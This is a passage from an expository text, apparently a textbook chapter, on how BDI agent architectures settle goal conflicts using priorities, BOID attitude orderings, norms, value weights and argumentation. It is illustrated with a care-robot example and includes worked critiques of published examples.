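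Suppose that at ten to eight the robot has these three intentions:

| Intention | Priority | Time needed | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge the battery | 20 | 30 minutes | in 40 minutes |
| Deliver the medicine | 15 | 8 minutes | in 10 minutes |
| Bring in the post | 5 | 5 minutes | in 12 minutes |

The robot keeps the goal of charging, which has the highest priority. It can also keep the medicine delivery, which would take 8 minutes, within its limit of 10. Charging would then finish after 8 + 30 = 38 minutes, within its limit of 40. The post does not fit, because the robot would finish it after 8 + 5 = 13 minutes, one minute late. The robot therefore delivers the medicine and then charges. It would use priority to choose between these two goals only if there were no time for both.

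When an agent doesn't have time to pursue all its goals, its choice can depend on whether it uses priorities or utilities. An AgentSpeak(RT) agent will keep one intention of priority 15 even if it has to drop two of priority 14. An agent that treated the same numbers as utilities and added them up would keep the two, since their total of 28 is more than 15. The numbers alone don't determine whether several lesser goals can together outweigh a greater one, so the programmer has to decide.

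### What the number leaves out

A priority of 15 on the delivery doesn't record why the delivery matters. The programmer may have chosen it because a late dose could harm the woman, because the clinic fines the care company for late doses, or because the robot repeatedly failed to deliver the medicine during testing. The program would behave the same way in all three cases. In an example from Vikhorev and colleagues, a trading agent's priorities depend on both the importance of the client and the type of goods. Once these are combined into one number, the agent can't recover how much each contributed.

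The missing reason matters when circumstances change. If the nurse calls to say today's pill is only a vitamin, a robot that delivers it for the sake of the woman's health should be more likely to let her sleep. But the program doesn't link the number to her health, so the priority stays at 15 until somebody changes it. The number also doesn't help the robot rank a goal it has not had before, such as calling a doctor.

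Priority doesn't help the robot choose between plans either. In AgentSpeak(RT), an intention takes its priority from the event that started it, so the delivery has priority 15 whether the robot rings the bell or speaks softly.

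## Can a fixed order of obligations, intentions and desires settle conflicts?

A programmer could rank whole kinds of attitude instead of numbering every goal, for example by putting everything the agent ought to do ahead of everything it desires. *The BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001) presents an agent that works this way. BOID stands for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires, where an obligation is what a norm requires of the agent.

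Many programs contain no explicit obligations, because their programmers write them to behave correctly. But an autonomous agent may break an obligation when it has a stronger desire, and it has to drop some obligations when they conflict. In both cases it needs a record of its obligations.

### Fifteen conflicts and six types of agent

A conflict can involve any combination of the four attitudes, which gives 2<sup>4</sup> − 1 = 15 types. Four types arise within a single attitude, as when an obligation to be honest conflicts with an obligation to be polite. Another six involve two attitudes, four involve three, and one involves all four. In one three-way conflict, a traveller intends to go to a conference, desires a luxury hotel, and is obliged not to stay in one if she goes. Any two of these are compatible, but all three together are not.

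Broersen and colleagues settle conflicts between beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires by ranking the four kinds of attitude. Of the 4! = 24 possible orders, they keep only the 3! = 6 that put beliefs first. Otherwise an agent that wants a long holiday, but believes it can't get time off work, could conclude that it is going on holiday anyway.

Putting beliefs first makes sense only if the belief and the desire are about the same time. In *Beliefs, Obligations, Intentions, and Desires as Components in an Agent Architecture*, Broersen, Dastani and van der Torre (2005) give the example of an agent that believes a fence is white and desires it to be green. These don't conflict, because the belief is about the present and the agent can paint the fence later. A care robot whose program ignored this difference in time would discard its desire for a full battery whenever it believed the battery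 was low, so it would never charge.

The order of obligations, intentions and desires determines the agent's type. A social agent puts obligations before desires, and a selfish agent does the opposite. A stable agent puts intentions before both, and an open-minded agent puts them after both.

### Building an extension

A BOID agent stores its attitudes as rules of the form "if *a*, then *w*". A belief rule might be that if it rains, the streets get wet. Each rule also has a number, ρ, and the agent applies rules with lower numbers first. The set of conclusions it ends with is called an extension, and the agent builds it as follows:

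1. It starts with its observations, which no rule can override.
2. It finds the rules that apply, meaning that it has already concluded *a* and has not concluded the opposite of *w*.
3. It takes the applicable rule with the lowest number and adds *w*, along with anything that follows logically.
4. It repeats the last two steps until no rule adds anything new.

The extension then goes to a planner, which looks for actions that would make it true.

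Broersen and colleagues describe someone who intends to go to the cinema but is obliged to visit his mother. We can write the case with four rules. Two are beliefs: if he goes to the cinema he doesn't visit her, and if he visits her he doesn't go to the cinema. The other two are the intention and the obligation, which have no conditions. At the start neither belief rule applies, because he has not yet concluded that he will do either.

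| Step | Intentions before obligations | Obligations before intentions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intention adds: cinema | Obligation adds: visit |
| 2 | Belief adds: no visit | Belief adds: no cinema |
| 3 | Obligation can't apply | Intention can't apply |
| Extension | Cinema, no visit | Visit, no cinema |

Broersen and colleagues favour the first result unless the agent reconsiders its intention, since the purpose of intentions is to make behaviour stable. The six types divide evenly on the case:

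| Order | Obligations and desires | Place of intentions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIOD | Social | Stable | Cinema |
| BIDO | Selfish | Stable | Cinema |
| BDIO | Selfish | In between | Cinema |
| BOID | Social | In between | Visit |
| BODI | Social | Open-minded | Visit |
| BDOI | Selfish | Open-minded | Visit |

The names can mislead. A social agent of type BIOD leaves his mother waiting, while a selfish agent of type BDOI visits her. This is because the cinema trip is in the program only as an intention. If the program also listed a desire to see the film, the BDOI agent would go to the cinema. (The names also vary between papers. In 2002 an agent counted as stable if its intentions came before its desires, wherever its obligations stood.)

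### A flaw in the printed definition

The 2001 paper defines the procedure by

E<sub>0</sub> = W and E<sub>*i*+1</sub> = Th(E<sub>*i*</sub> ∪ {*w*}),

where W is the set of observations, Th adds all logical consequences, and *w* comes from the applicable rule with the lowest ρ. A rule is applicable to E if *a* ∈ E and ¬*w* ∉ E.

Taken literally, this definition can make the agent repeat the same rule indefinitely. Once the agent has added *w*, it still has *a* and still lacks ¬*w*, so the rule remains applicable. The agent will choose it again at every step unless a rule with a lower number becomes applicable. This does no harm in the cinema case, because neither of the two remaining rules could apply anyway. But if the man were also obliged to ring his mother when he doesn't visit, he would keep applying the belief that he isn't visiting and never ring her.

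The paper's conference example conflicts with the literal definition. The agent starts with the belief that the secretary has booked an expensive ticket. Under the definition, it should get stuck on that belief, but Broersen and colleagues report an extension in which it also goes to the conference. They evidently meant what they explain elsewhere in the paper, that an extension moves on to the next component when the current one no longer changes it.

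Dastani and van der Torre (2002), in *A Classification of Cognitive Agents*, correct the definition by adding a third condition, *w* ∉ Th(E), so that a rule stops being applicable once the agent has its conclusion. The 2005 article describes each component by the output it gives for each input, without restating the procedure or the order in which the agent derives its conclusions. A programmer should therefore follow the 2002 version, taking care that the highest number goes first there.

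### Al, Bob and Chris

So far each rule has had its own number, which leads to a single extension. If two rules have the same number, the agent tries each separately and may end up with several extensions. Broersen and colleagues explain why this is useful with an example from earlier work by Frank Dignum and others. Al is obliged to do one task for Bob and another for Chris, but he can't do both. He also ought to tell Bob if he does not intend to do Bob's task.

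Only the first two obligations clash. If Al considered only these, he might drop Bob's task because it is trivial. But he would then have to tell Bob, and if he didn't, he could get a reputation for being unreliable. The duty to tell Bob arises only once Al has decided to drop the task, so an agent that settles each clash as it comes up would overlook this duty when deciding.

BOID therefore works out both extensions before choosing. In one, Al does Bob's task. In the other, he does Chris's task instead and tells Bob. A separate component ranks the extensions and sends the best one to the planner. If the planner can't find a way to carry it out, perhaps because Al can't contact Bob, it receives the next best.

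Broersen and colleagues don't settle how to rank the extensions. They list six options, such as choosing at random or preferring extensions with more beliefs or more desires, and note that all have drawbacks. For instance, counting obligations would wrongly favour helping Chris here. Al fulfils one obligation if he helps Bob and two if he helps Chris, but the second of those two exists only because he has let Bob down.

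### When a minor duty comes first

Ranking whole kinds of attitude also gives bad results when a trivial duty conflicts with a vital desire. Suppose the care company forbids its robot to cross a freshly mopped floor, and the robot wants to go to the woman if she falls. She slips in the kitchen just after it has been mopped. A social robot first concludes that it must not enter the kitchen, which rules out its desire to go to her. A selfish robot would go to her, but it would also put its desire for a full battery before its duty to deliver her medicine.

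The programmer could make helping her an obligation too. The robot would then have two conflicting obligations, and the order of the four kinds would not settle which comes first.

Dastani and van der Torre anticipate that an agent may prefer some obligations to some desires, but other desires to other obligations. They suggest dividing the components into smaller ones and ranking those. The programmer could rank emergencies above house rules, and house rules above the robot's other desires. The robot would then cross the wet floor.

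This fixes the kitchen case, but it gives up much of what made agent types attractive. Dastani and van der Torre wanted them for applications where nobody can specify the right behaviour for each situation in advance. To rank individual rules, somebody has to think about the situations in which they conflict. With 50 rules there are 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs, though many will never clash. The ranking also ignores degree, so a dose that can wait an hour and one that cannot would need separate rules. As in any lexicographic order, no number of lower-ranked duties could outweigh a higher one.

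Some errors remain however the programmer orders the rules. Broersen (2020), in *How to make the BOID ethical (and other observations)*, a set of lecture slides, gives this example:

- Intention: go to the party.
- Desire: if you go to the party, drive.
- Intention: if you drive, don't drink.
- Obligation: if you go to the party, drink with your friends.

Suppose the agent puts intentions first, then obligations, then desires, and it decides to go to the party. Its intention not to drink if it drives doesn't apply yet, because it hasn't decided to drive. It therefore follows the obligation to drink, and then the desire to drive. The intention not to drink now applies, but the agent has already concluded that it will drink. It ends up drinking and driving, against an intention that ranks above both the obligation and the desire.

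If the programmer ranks the desire to drive above the obligation to drink, and keeps the intention not to drink above both, the agent drives and stays sober. But no order of these four rules makes it drink and leave the car at home. Once it is going to the party, the desire to drive applies unless something rules out driving, and none of the four rules does. Broersen points to the lack of reasoning in reverse, from "if you drive, don't drink" to "if you drink, don't drive". The programmer has to add the second rule by hand. (We had to do the same in the cinema case, which needed two belief rules to express one incompatibility.)

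Comparing extensions can't resolve the party example either, because the agent builds only one there. In another of Broersen's examples, an agent ought to help a neighbour, ought to say it is coming if it helps, and ought not to say so if it doesn't. It intends not to help. If intentions and obligations have equal rank, the agent builds two extensions. In one it helps and says it is coming, and in the other it does neither. Broersen counts only the second as correct, since it fits what the agent intends, and notes that ordering the obligations among themselves doesn't rule out the first. Ranking intentions above obligations does, but the agent then consistently neither helps nor says it is coming, even though it ought to help.

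### Putting the reasons into the program

Broersen also argues that the morality in a BOID agent lies in its obligation rules, and so ultimately comes from the programmer who wrote them. He doubts that a rule such as "you need to help your neighbour" can be a real moral source, because somebody would have to write one for every situation. An agent could instead learn its rules from examples, but he thinks this leads to moral relativism. He suggests adding a component for general principles such as fairness, proportionality and tolerance, but does not explain how it would work.

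Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2022) extend the BOID architecture to create BOID*. Their main example is an agent that has promised to meet a friend for lunch and comes across a drowning child on the way. The original BOID can handle this if the programmer ranks the duty to help above the duty to meet the friend, but the program then has no record of why helping is more important.

BOID* adds rules that specify what the agent ought to do for a given purpose. For example, it ought to help the child in order to save a life, and to meet the friend in order to keep a promise. Saving lives and keeping promises need no further justification in the program, so they serve as values. The programmer ranks these values instead of ranking the duties to help the child and meet the friend.

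The agent first derives goals from its observations, beliefs and earlier intentions, which gives it the goal of going to lunch. It then deliberates by working backwards from its purposes. One chain leads from saving a life to helping, and from there to the fact that a child is drowning. The other leads from keeping promises to going to lunch. Neither chain contradicts what the agent firmly believes, so it chooses between them by the ranking of its purposes. It adopts the intention to help if a child is drowning and demotes its intention to meet the friend.

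One ranking of purposes can cover many duties. If the care robot ranks the woman's safety above clean floors, it has a reason to cross the mopped kitchen, and it would have the same reason to cross a newly waxed hallway. But somebody still has to supply the ranking as a number. Pandžić and colleagues plan to replace priorities with rules about when one kind of consideration is more important than another.

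Anyone who implements BOID* will also have to correct its definitions. The agent demotes an intention by setting its priority to 0, but when deriving goals it applies the rule with the lowest number first. If the other priorities are positive, demoting the lunch intention would put it first, and the agent would leave the child in the water. The paper also uses the 2001 condition for when a rule is applicable, without the 2002 correction.

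### Turning norms into goals

*Engineering norm-aware BDI agents* (Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that does not rank obligations and desires. It turns each norm into a goal with its own plans, so the agent decides whether to comply in the same way as it decides anything else. The paper's example is a commuter who can walk, drive, share a ride or take public transport, where passengers must have a ticket or pay a fine.

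The ticket norm becomes a goal with three plans: buy a ticket, knowingly travel without one, or do nothing because the norm does not apply to the agent. The programmer links this goal to the public transport plan, at a point where the agent can still buy a ticket. The programmer also labels each plan with properties such as speed and cost, and states which properties the agent prefers. The labels on the ticket plans also count towards the public transport plan, so the agent considers the fare or the fine before deciding how to travel.

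All of this fits into ordinary Jason plans, beliefs and context conditions. Winikoff and colleagues compare their method with seven earlier approaches. Only one of these, based on social commitments, works without changes to the BDI platform, and it doesn't let the agent decide to break a norm.

Prohibitions are harder to handle. If a norm forbids an action, such as ringing the bell, the programmer can replace every use of the bell with a goal that lets the agent choose whether to comply. But if it forbids a result, such as waking the woman, the agent would have to predict which of its plans lead to that result, and BDI platforms don't normally make such predictions. Winikoff and colleagues suggest forbidding the action that leads to the result, which they say often works, though a ban on the bell would still allow the soft voice. Their method also relies on the programmer to find where a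 norm matters, and they have not yet tried it on a large system.

In the commuter example, the agent prefers faster options and uses cost to break ties. Driving costs 2 units, a ticket costs 1, and the expected fine for travelling without a ticket is 1.5, allowing for the chance of not getting caught. An agent that values sustainability treats public transport as equal in speed to driving, so its choice depends on cost. It also multiplies the ticket price by a weight, which is lower the more it values spending on the public good. The agent buys a ticket if the weight is 0.5, but travels without one if the weight is 2, because the ticket then counts as 2 units. If driving is cheaper than both the weighted ticket and the expected fine, the agent drives, although without the norm it would have taken the train.

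A trivial duty no longer takes precedence over a vital need, because a small fine won't keep the agent from doing something important. But the agent can also have little reason to keep a serious duty if nobody is likely to notice a violation. The plan for travelling without a ticket is labelled "reputation loss", but the label has no effect in the example because the preferences cover only speed, cost and sustainability. The programmer doesn't have to assign a number to every norm, since preferences can be any ranking without cycles. If the programmer does use numbers, a small change can reverse the agent's conduct. The commuter buys a ticket with a weight of 1.4 but not with 1.6.

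## How can numerical value weights choose a plan?

The commuter could compare a ticket with a fine because both cost money, but a care robot often has to compare things with no common unit, such as a woman's health and her comfort. One method is to score each plan on every value, multiply each score by that value's weight, and choose the plan with the best total. BDI researchers reached this method in stages, beginning with preferences about particular features of a plan.

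### Preferences about a holiday

*Preference-based reasoning in BDI agent systems* (Visser, Thangarajah and colleagues, 2015) describes a program that books holidays and lets each user state preferences beforehand. The programmer labels the plans with their costs and properties such as the type of accommodation. An algorithm then passes these labels up the goal-plan tree, so the user can see what may vary without knowing how the plans work.

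Each preference gives every plan a penalty between 0 and 100, where 0 means that the plan fully satisfies the preference. The program adds up the penalties and tries the plan with the lowest total first. If that plan fails, it tries the next one on the list. Suppose a user would rather stay in a hotel than a hostel, and also wants to spend as little as possible on accommodation:

| Plan | Penalty for type | Penalty for cost | Total |
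|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel, at least $200 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Hostel, $100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The two plans tie. If the user lowers the penalty for a hostel to 50, the hostel wins because the hotel's penalty is still 100. The cost penalty doesn't depend on how much more the hotel costs, because a preference for spending as little as possible only separates the cheapest plan from the rest. A hotel that cost $101 would get the same penalty.

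Preferences can also have conditions, such as flying with a certain airline if the accommodation is a five-star hotel. The program then books the accommodation first, so that it can check the condition before choosing a flight. Conditional preferences therefore affect the order of subgoals as well as the choice of plans.

A value such as thrift would apply when a program chooses lodging or a meal, whereas a preference for hotels would apply only to lodging.

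### Softgoals and the motorcycle

Nunes and Luck (2014), in *Softgoal-based Plan Selection in Model-driven BDI Agents*, use broader standards called softgoals. A softgoal is an objective that a plan satisfies to some degree, such as saving money, and Nunes and Luck note that writers on decision-making call such objectives values. The agent chooses the plan *p* with the highest utility,

U(*p*) = Σ<sub>*g*</sub> w(*g*) · E(*p*, *g*),

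where w(*g*) is the weight of softgoal *g*, and E(*p*, *g*) is the plan's expected contribution to it, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The weights add up to 1.

They tested this on an agent that has to get to work. It can crash or be robbed on the way, with different probabilities for each means of transport. Their figures give these expected contributions:

| Plan | Safety from crashes | Security from robbery | Speed | Low cost | Comfort |
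|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.019 | 0.855 | 0.20 |
| Bus | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.351 | 0.650 | 0.40 |
| Car | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.587 | 0.085 | 0.80 |
| Motorcycle | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.578 | 0.315 | 0.50 |

Suppose an agent gives speed a weight of 0.6, low cost 0.3 and safety 0.1. The motorcycle then scores 0.51, the bus 0.50, the car 0.46 and the bicycle 0.36. The agent chooses the motorcycle, despite a 30 per cent chance of crashing on each trip.

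Nunes and Luck ran 5,000 trials with random weights. The agent chose the car 2,903 times, the motorcycle 1,026 times, the bus 764 times and the bicycle 307 times. They explain that an agent may accept the risk of a crash to arrive sooner. But a crash counts as the slowest possible journey, so the car has a slightly higher expected speed than the motorcycle, which is better only on cost.

The agent's average satisfaction was 0.66, compared with 0.64 for always driving and 0.60 for choosing at random. Nunes and Luck measured satisfaction with the same weights the agent used to choose, so the trials show that its choices fit those weights well but don't test whether the weights were good.

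These weights also don't change in response to the agent's past choices. An agent that has given up comfort every day for a month will give it the same weight tomorrow unless somebody changes the number.

### Values that run low

Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues (2017), in *No Pizza for You*, add a record of how well the agent has served each value so far. Their example is a robot that provides meals for an elderly person. The model has five parts:

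- Each value *v* has a target, T(*v*), which stays fixed.
- Each value also has a state, S(*v*), which measures on the same scale how well satisfied the value is now.
- Plans carry annotations that specify how much they raise or lower each state. Eating pizza, for example, lowers health by 5.
- The states decay over time, so a value that the agent does nothing to promote falls further below its target. The programmer chooses the rate.
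- Each value has a salience, sal(*v*, *g*), which specifies how much it matters for the goal *g*. Wealth might matter more when buying food than when choosing a film.

When the robot has to choose between plans for a goal, it looks for the one that minimizes

Σ<sub>*v*</sub> sal(*v*, *g*) × (max{T(*v*) − S(*v*), 0})²,

where S(*v*) is the state after the plan. The difference T(*v*) − S(*v*) is the value's shortfall. If the state is above the target, the shortfall counts as 0, so the robot gets no credit for raising it further.

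Squaring makes a large shortfall more urgent than a small one. If health is 20 points below its target, raising it by 10 reduces the total by 20² − 10² = 300. If it is 80 points below, the same increase reduces the total by 80² − 70² = 1,500. A neglected value therefore becomes more urgent as it decays, even if its salience stays the same.

Suppose that each morning for several days, the care robot can either wake the woman for a walk, which raises her health by 10, or let her sleep, which raises her autonomy by 10. Health and autonomy each have a target of 100 and a salience of 1, and both fall by 5 overnight.

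| Morning | Health | Autonomy | Total if it wakes her | Total if it lets her sleep | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82 | 90 | 164 | 324 | Wake her |
| 2 | 87 | 85 | 234 | 194 | Let her sleep |
| 3 | 82 | 90 | 164 | 324 | Wake her |

The robot will alternate as long as nothing else changes. This seems reasonable for walks, where the weekly total is what matters. It would be strange to treat a promise not to wake her this way, because keeping it on Tuesday doesn't make it less binding on Wednesday.

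Cranefield and colleagues also imagine someone who is trying to lose weight but eats cake on his birthday. He could still walk to the shop for the cake instead of driving, because the value he places on health applies to how he travels as well as what he eats. A preference about cake would not have influenced how he got to the shop.

### Choosing a meal

In the paper's main example, the robot can serve toast, a frozen meal, pizza from a local company or pizza from a cheaper multinational chain. Four values matter: the person's desires, health, wealth, and the sustainability of the meal. The annotations add up to these changes:

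| Meal | Desire | Health | Wealth | Sustainability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen meal | +10 | +10 | −7 | +15 |
| Toast | +5 | −10 | −1 | +20 |
| Local pizza | +20 | −3 | −20 | +8.5 |
| Chain pizza | +20 | −5 | −10 | −5 |

The figures for the local pizza are partly averages because the robot's user walks or drives there depending on the weather, each with a probability of one half. Walking adds 4 to health and 10 to sustainability, while driving adds nothing to health and 7 to sustainability. Eating the pizza then takes 5 from health, so the average change in health is −3.

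All four targets are 100, the saliences are equal, and the states are 110 for desire, 50 for health, 80 for wealth and 20 for sustainability. After the frozen meal, desire would be at 120, health at 60, wealth at 73 and sustainability at 35. Desire is above its target and adds nothing. The total is 40² + 27² + 65² = 6,554. The same calculation for each meal gives:

| Meal | Health shortfall | Wealth shortfall | Sustainability shortfall | Total |
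|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen meal | 40 | 27 | 65 | 6,554 |
| Toast | 60 | 21 | 60 | 7,641 |
| Local pizza | 53 | 40 | 71.5 | 9,521.25 |
| Chain pizza | 55 | 30 | 85 | 11,150 |

The frozen meal has the lowest total, so the solver should choose it. But Cranefield and colleagues report that their solver chose the local pizza, which has the third-lowest total. The publisher's page for *No Pizza for You* gives the same numbers and has no correction notice.

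Changing the saliences can't make the local pizza beat the frozen meal. The frozen meal is better for health, wealth and sustainability, and the local pizza is better only for desire, which is already above its target. Both pizzas would also leave the robot with a higher total than serving nothing, which scores 50² + 20² + 80² = 9,300.

The formula can recommend the local pizza for someone who has gone without the food she likes but is otherwise doing well. If desire were at 20, health at 110, wealth at 120 and sustainability at 95, the local pizza would have the lowest score, at 3,600, compared with 3,700 for the chain pizza, 4,900 for the frozen meal and 5,625 for toast.

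The paper also reports the best meal in three other situations, without giving the states. The frozen meal is best if all four values are equally important. This fits the formula when, for instance, every state is 50 and the saliences are equal. Toast is best if wealth is overriding, which also fits, because toast is the cheapest. The chain pizza is best if wealth is somewhat more important than the other values and sustainability doesn't matter. Cranefield and colleagues attribute this to the money it saves. The saving explains why the chain pizza would rank above the local one, which costs 20 points of wealth instead of 10. But the frozen meal costs only 7, so the chain pizza could rank above it only by satisfying desire.

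These discrepancies are in the example, and the formula itself is usable. But a programmer testing an implementation should expect the frozen meal in the main case, not the paper's answer.

### Following the solver's choice

An ordinary BDI interpreter would handle this tree badly even with the annotations, because it doesn't look ahead. The robot first chooses a meal, then prepares it, then serves it. The only annotations at the first step are for desire: 20 for pizza, 10 for the frozen meal and 5 for toast. The losses of health and wealth come later in the tree, after the robot has settled on pizza.

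Cranefield and colleagues therefore compare complete routes through the tree. When the programmer writes `VBR(G)` in place of an ordinary subgoal, a compiler turns the tree below that goal into constraints. For example, the robot must choose exactly one plan for each goal, and if it has chosen pizza it can't then make toast. A standard solver then finds the route with the lowest total. The meal example had 194 variables and 370 constraints, and the solver took about 0.23 seconds.

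The interpreter follows the route the solver has chosen because the compiler adds a test to each plan's context condition. The test makes a plan applicable only if it is on that route. This works in Jason without changes to the platform, but the program can't acquire new plans while it runs.

If the chosen route fails, the robot must be able to abandon it. Cranefield and colleagues advise programmers to post the goal again without the solver's choice attached. The added tests then accept every plan, so the interpreter chooses by its usual rule, such as the order of the plans in the file. If the oven breaks while the frozen meal is cooking, the robot could order the chain pizza only because that plan comes first. The programmer could instead call the solver again, but would have to make sure the solver accounts for the broken oven.

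The method also chooses only between ways of achieving a goal the robot has already adopted. It could help the care robot choose between the bell and the soft voice, but not decide whether to charge the battery before delivering the medicine, because charging and delivery belong to separate intentions.

### Matching plans to a personality

The numbers on a plan can represent personality traits instead of values. *VEsNA-Pro* (Gatti, Casale and colleagues, 2026) labels plans with traits so that video game characters behave differently from one another. Each character has a score between −1 and 1 for each trait, such as conscientiousness, and prefers plans whose labels match its scores.

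In their example, Alice is behind on a deadline when somebody invites her to a party. Her conscientiousness is −0.4. Going to the party has a label of −1, and switching on her laptop has a label of 0.05. Gatti and colleagues offer three ways to measure the match, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Measure | Party | Laptop | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| How close the two numbers are | 0.70 | 0.775 | Laptop |
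| Product of the two numbers, rescaled | 0.70 | 0.49 | Party |
| Whether they point the same way | 1 | 0 | Party |

Alice's personality and the labels are the same in each row, but her choice depends on which measure the programmer picks. She can also choose at random, with better matches more likely. Under the second measure, she would then go to the party about 59 per cent of the time.

The labels save much programming work. Five traits at three levels each give 3<sup>5</sup> = 243 possible personalities, and in the worst case a programmer using ordinary context conditions would have to cover them all. A program that chose plans by value priorities could avoid the same problem by keeping the priorities separate from the plans.

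Gatti and colleagues tested whether people could recognize the personalities by having 93 participants each read one of four conversations between two characters and rate both. The ratings matched the direction of the intended trait in seven of eight cases for extraversion and for neuroticism, six for conscientiousness, five for agreeableness and only one for openness.

A character can be recognizable without making good choices. If Alice's conscientiousness were −1, abandoning her deadline would match it perfectly. In Watson's terms, the labels describe what moves her to act, and she may not value any of it.

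In this system, carrying out a plan can raise or lower a character's moods, such as suspicion, and the character then prefers plans that match its new mood. A character that acts on its suspicion may therefore become more suspicious. In the 2017 model, by contrast, promoting a value brings it closer to its target and makes it less urgent, so other values can then take priority.

### Where the numbers come from

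The meal example involves only four meals but needs 18 annotations, four targets, four initial states, four saliences, a rate of decay and the probability of good weather. Cranefield and colleagues take these as given. They don't explain, for instance, why toast should lower health twice as much as pizza does.

Some of these numbers can be quite wrong without affecting the choice. In the main example, the frozen meal would still beat toast if it lowered health by 1 instead of raising it by 10. A programmer can test each annotation by changing it until the winner changes, then spend time on the estimates that most affect the choice.

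The states are harder to get right because they keep changing. The robot can look up how much money somebody has, which Cranefield and colleagues accept as an approximation of wealth, but it has no similar measure of autonomy. If it adds the annotations to the old states, it will raise her recorded health by 10 after serving a frozen meal, whether or not she eats it. Over a few weeks such errors could add up, and the robot might neglect her health because it has recorded her as eating well.

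Nunes and Luck list their method's need for numbers as a limitation, and suggest using existing techniques for finding out people's preferences. These techniques would help set the weights, since people can say whether they care more about cost or comfort, but they would help less with facts such as the probability of a crash.

Winikoff and Frank Dignum, who helped develop the 2017 model, later moved away from a single total. In Winikoff and colleagues' method for norms, the programmer ranks the labels on plans instead of adding up scores. This method needs fewer numbers, but the programmer has to specify what happens when one plan is faster and the other is cheaper.

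### Do values share a scale?

Adding the shortfalls assumes that a point of health is comparable with a point of wealth. Suppose the programmer of the meal robot had used smaller units for wealth, so that every old point became three new ones. The wealth target would be 300 and the current state 240. The frozen meal would cost 21 points and toast 3. The person's actual wealth and the meals' actual prices would be unchanged.

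The frozen meal would now score 40² + 81² + 65² = 12,386, and toast would score 60² + 63² + 60² = 11,169, so the robot would serve toast. Because the formula squares each shortfall, making the units three times smaller has the same effect as multiplying the salience of wealth by nine.

Even if every value has a target of 100, the programmer still has to decide what 0 and 100 stand for. A loss of 10 points is trivial if 0 for health means a mild cold, but may be serious if 0 means death. Nunes and Luck's scale from 0 to 1 has the same problem. A crash and the most expensive possible journey both score 0, so only the weights can reflect how much worse a crash is.

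A designer could set the scale by asking people about particular trade-offs, such as how much money they would give up to avoid a certain loss of health. Other people could then check what the units mean. But the answers may differ between people, and some people may refuse to put a price on their health at all, which the formula cannot represent.

### Can comfort pay for harm?

The formula limits such trades in two ways. Comfort stops counting once it reaches its target, so the robot can't justify harming somebody by making her ever more comfortable. Harm also counts for more as it increases. If health starts at 90, losing 20 points adds 30² − 10² = 800 to the total, and losing another 20 adds 50² − 30² = 1,600. In Nunes and Luck's weighted sum, by contrast, losses of the same size always count equally.

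But these limits aren't always enough. Suppose the care robot can wake the woman for her medicine, which lowers comfort by 10 and raises health by 5, or let her sleep through the dose, which raises comfort by 30 and lowers health by 20. The targets for comfort and health are both 100, comfort is at 50, and she has slept badly all week.

| Health before | Salience of health | Total if it wakes her | Total if she misses the dose | Choice |
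|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1 | 3,625 | 1,300 | Misses the dose |
| 90 | 4 | 3,700 | 4,000 | Wakes her |
| 120 | 1 | 3,600 | 400 | Misses the dose |
| 120 | 1,000 | 3,600 | 400 | Misses the dose |

In the first case, her comfort is so low that improving it outweighs the harm. Raising the salience of health to 4 corrects this. But if her health is at 120, missing the dose lowers it to 100, which is still on target, so the harm counts as zero and multiplying it by any salience leaves the total unchanged. The rule that stops the robot from giving her endless comfort also makes it ignore any loss of health above the target.

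A programmer could raise the target for health so high that the state never reaches it. Health would then always have a shortfall, so the robot would keep favouring it in other decisions, such as what she may eat. If no gain in other values should ever justify certain harms, the programmer needs a rule other than weighting, such as a ban on plans that skip an urgent dose.

The model can also understate a small risk of serious harm, because it averages a plan's effects over the possible weather before squaring the shortfalls. For the local pizza, this makes a difference of only 6.25 points. But suppose health is exactly on target and a plan has a 1 per cent chance of lowering it by 100. The average loss is 1 point, which adds 1² = 1 to the total. Squaring the loss before averaging would add 0.01 × 100² = 100.

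Cranefield and colleagues also require that two opposing values are never both important at the same time. They follow the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who arranges values in a circle with opposing ones on opposite sides. The programmer has to choose annotations and saliences that meet this condition. It makes conflicts less frequent, but if the woman badly needs both her sleep and her medicine, no saliences that meet the condition would describe her situation correctly.

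## How can an agent argue from its values to an action?

A care robot could build arguments for and against each action, with a value as one of the premises, and work out which arguments survive. A nurse who disagrees with the robot can then dispute its reasoning, whereas if it chose by adding up weighted scores, the nurse would have only numbers to dispute. Somebody still has to rank values such as health and comfort, but doesn't have to put them on a common scale. Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney developed this method for BDI agents in *Agent Decision Making Using Argumentation About Actions* (2005).

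### From goals to values

They start from a pattern of reasoning that the philosopher Douglas Walton had described:

- The agent has goal G.
- Action A is enough to achieve G.
- So the agent ought to do A.

The conclusion is presumptive, which means it stands until somebody raises a good objection. Walton listed four critical questions that lead to objections. Are there other ways to achieve G? Is A possible? Does the agent have other goals to consider? Does A have other consequences?

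Suppose the care robot argues that it should ring the bell because that will get the medicine delivered. Walton's first question leads to an alternative, using the soft voice, which would also work. But Atkinson and Bench-Capon point out in their survey of the field, *Value-based Argumentation*, that Walton's pattern gives no reason to prefer either, since both achieve the goal.

Atkinson and colleagues find the word "goal" ambiguous here. It can mean the direct effects of an action, the state of affairs that the agent wanted those effects to bring about, or the value that this state promotes. Their own scheme keeps these apart:

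| Part of the argument | The care robot's version |
|---|---|
| In these circumstances | The dose is due and the woman is asleep |
| do this action | Speak softly and hand over the pill |
| to reach this state | She is awake and has the pill |
| which realises this goal | She takes her medicine at eight |
| which promotes this value | Health |

Separating the goal from the value lets people say exactly where they disagree. If today's pill is only a vitamin, the robot can still achieve the goal, but doing so does little for the woman's health. The robot can also look for a different goal that promotes the same value, such as finding out whether the dose can wait. The constraint solver for value weights could not search for another goal in this way.

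### Eleven ways to object

The new scheme has sixteen critical questions. Five of them are about how the problem is represented, such as whether the action is possible at all. The other eleven fall into four groups:

| What they challenge | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The facts | 1. Are the circumstances as described? 2. Will the action have these consequences? 3. Will the consequences achieve the goal? | She may already be awake |
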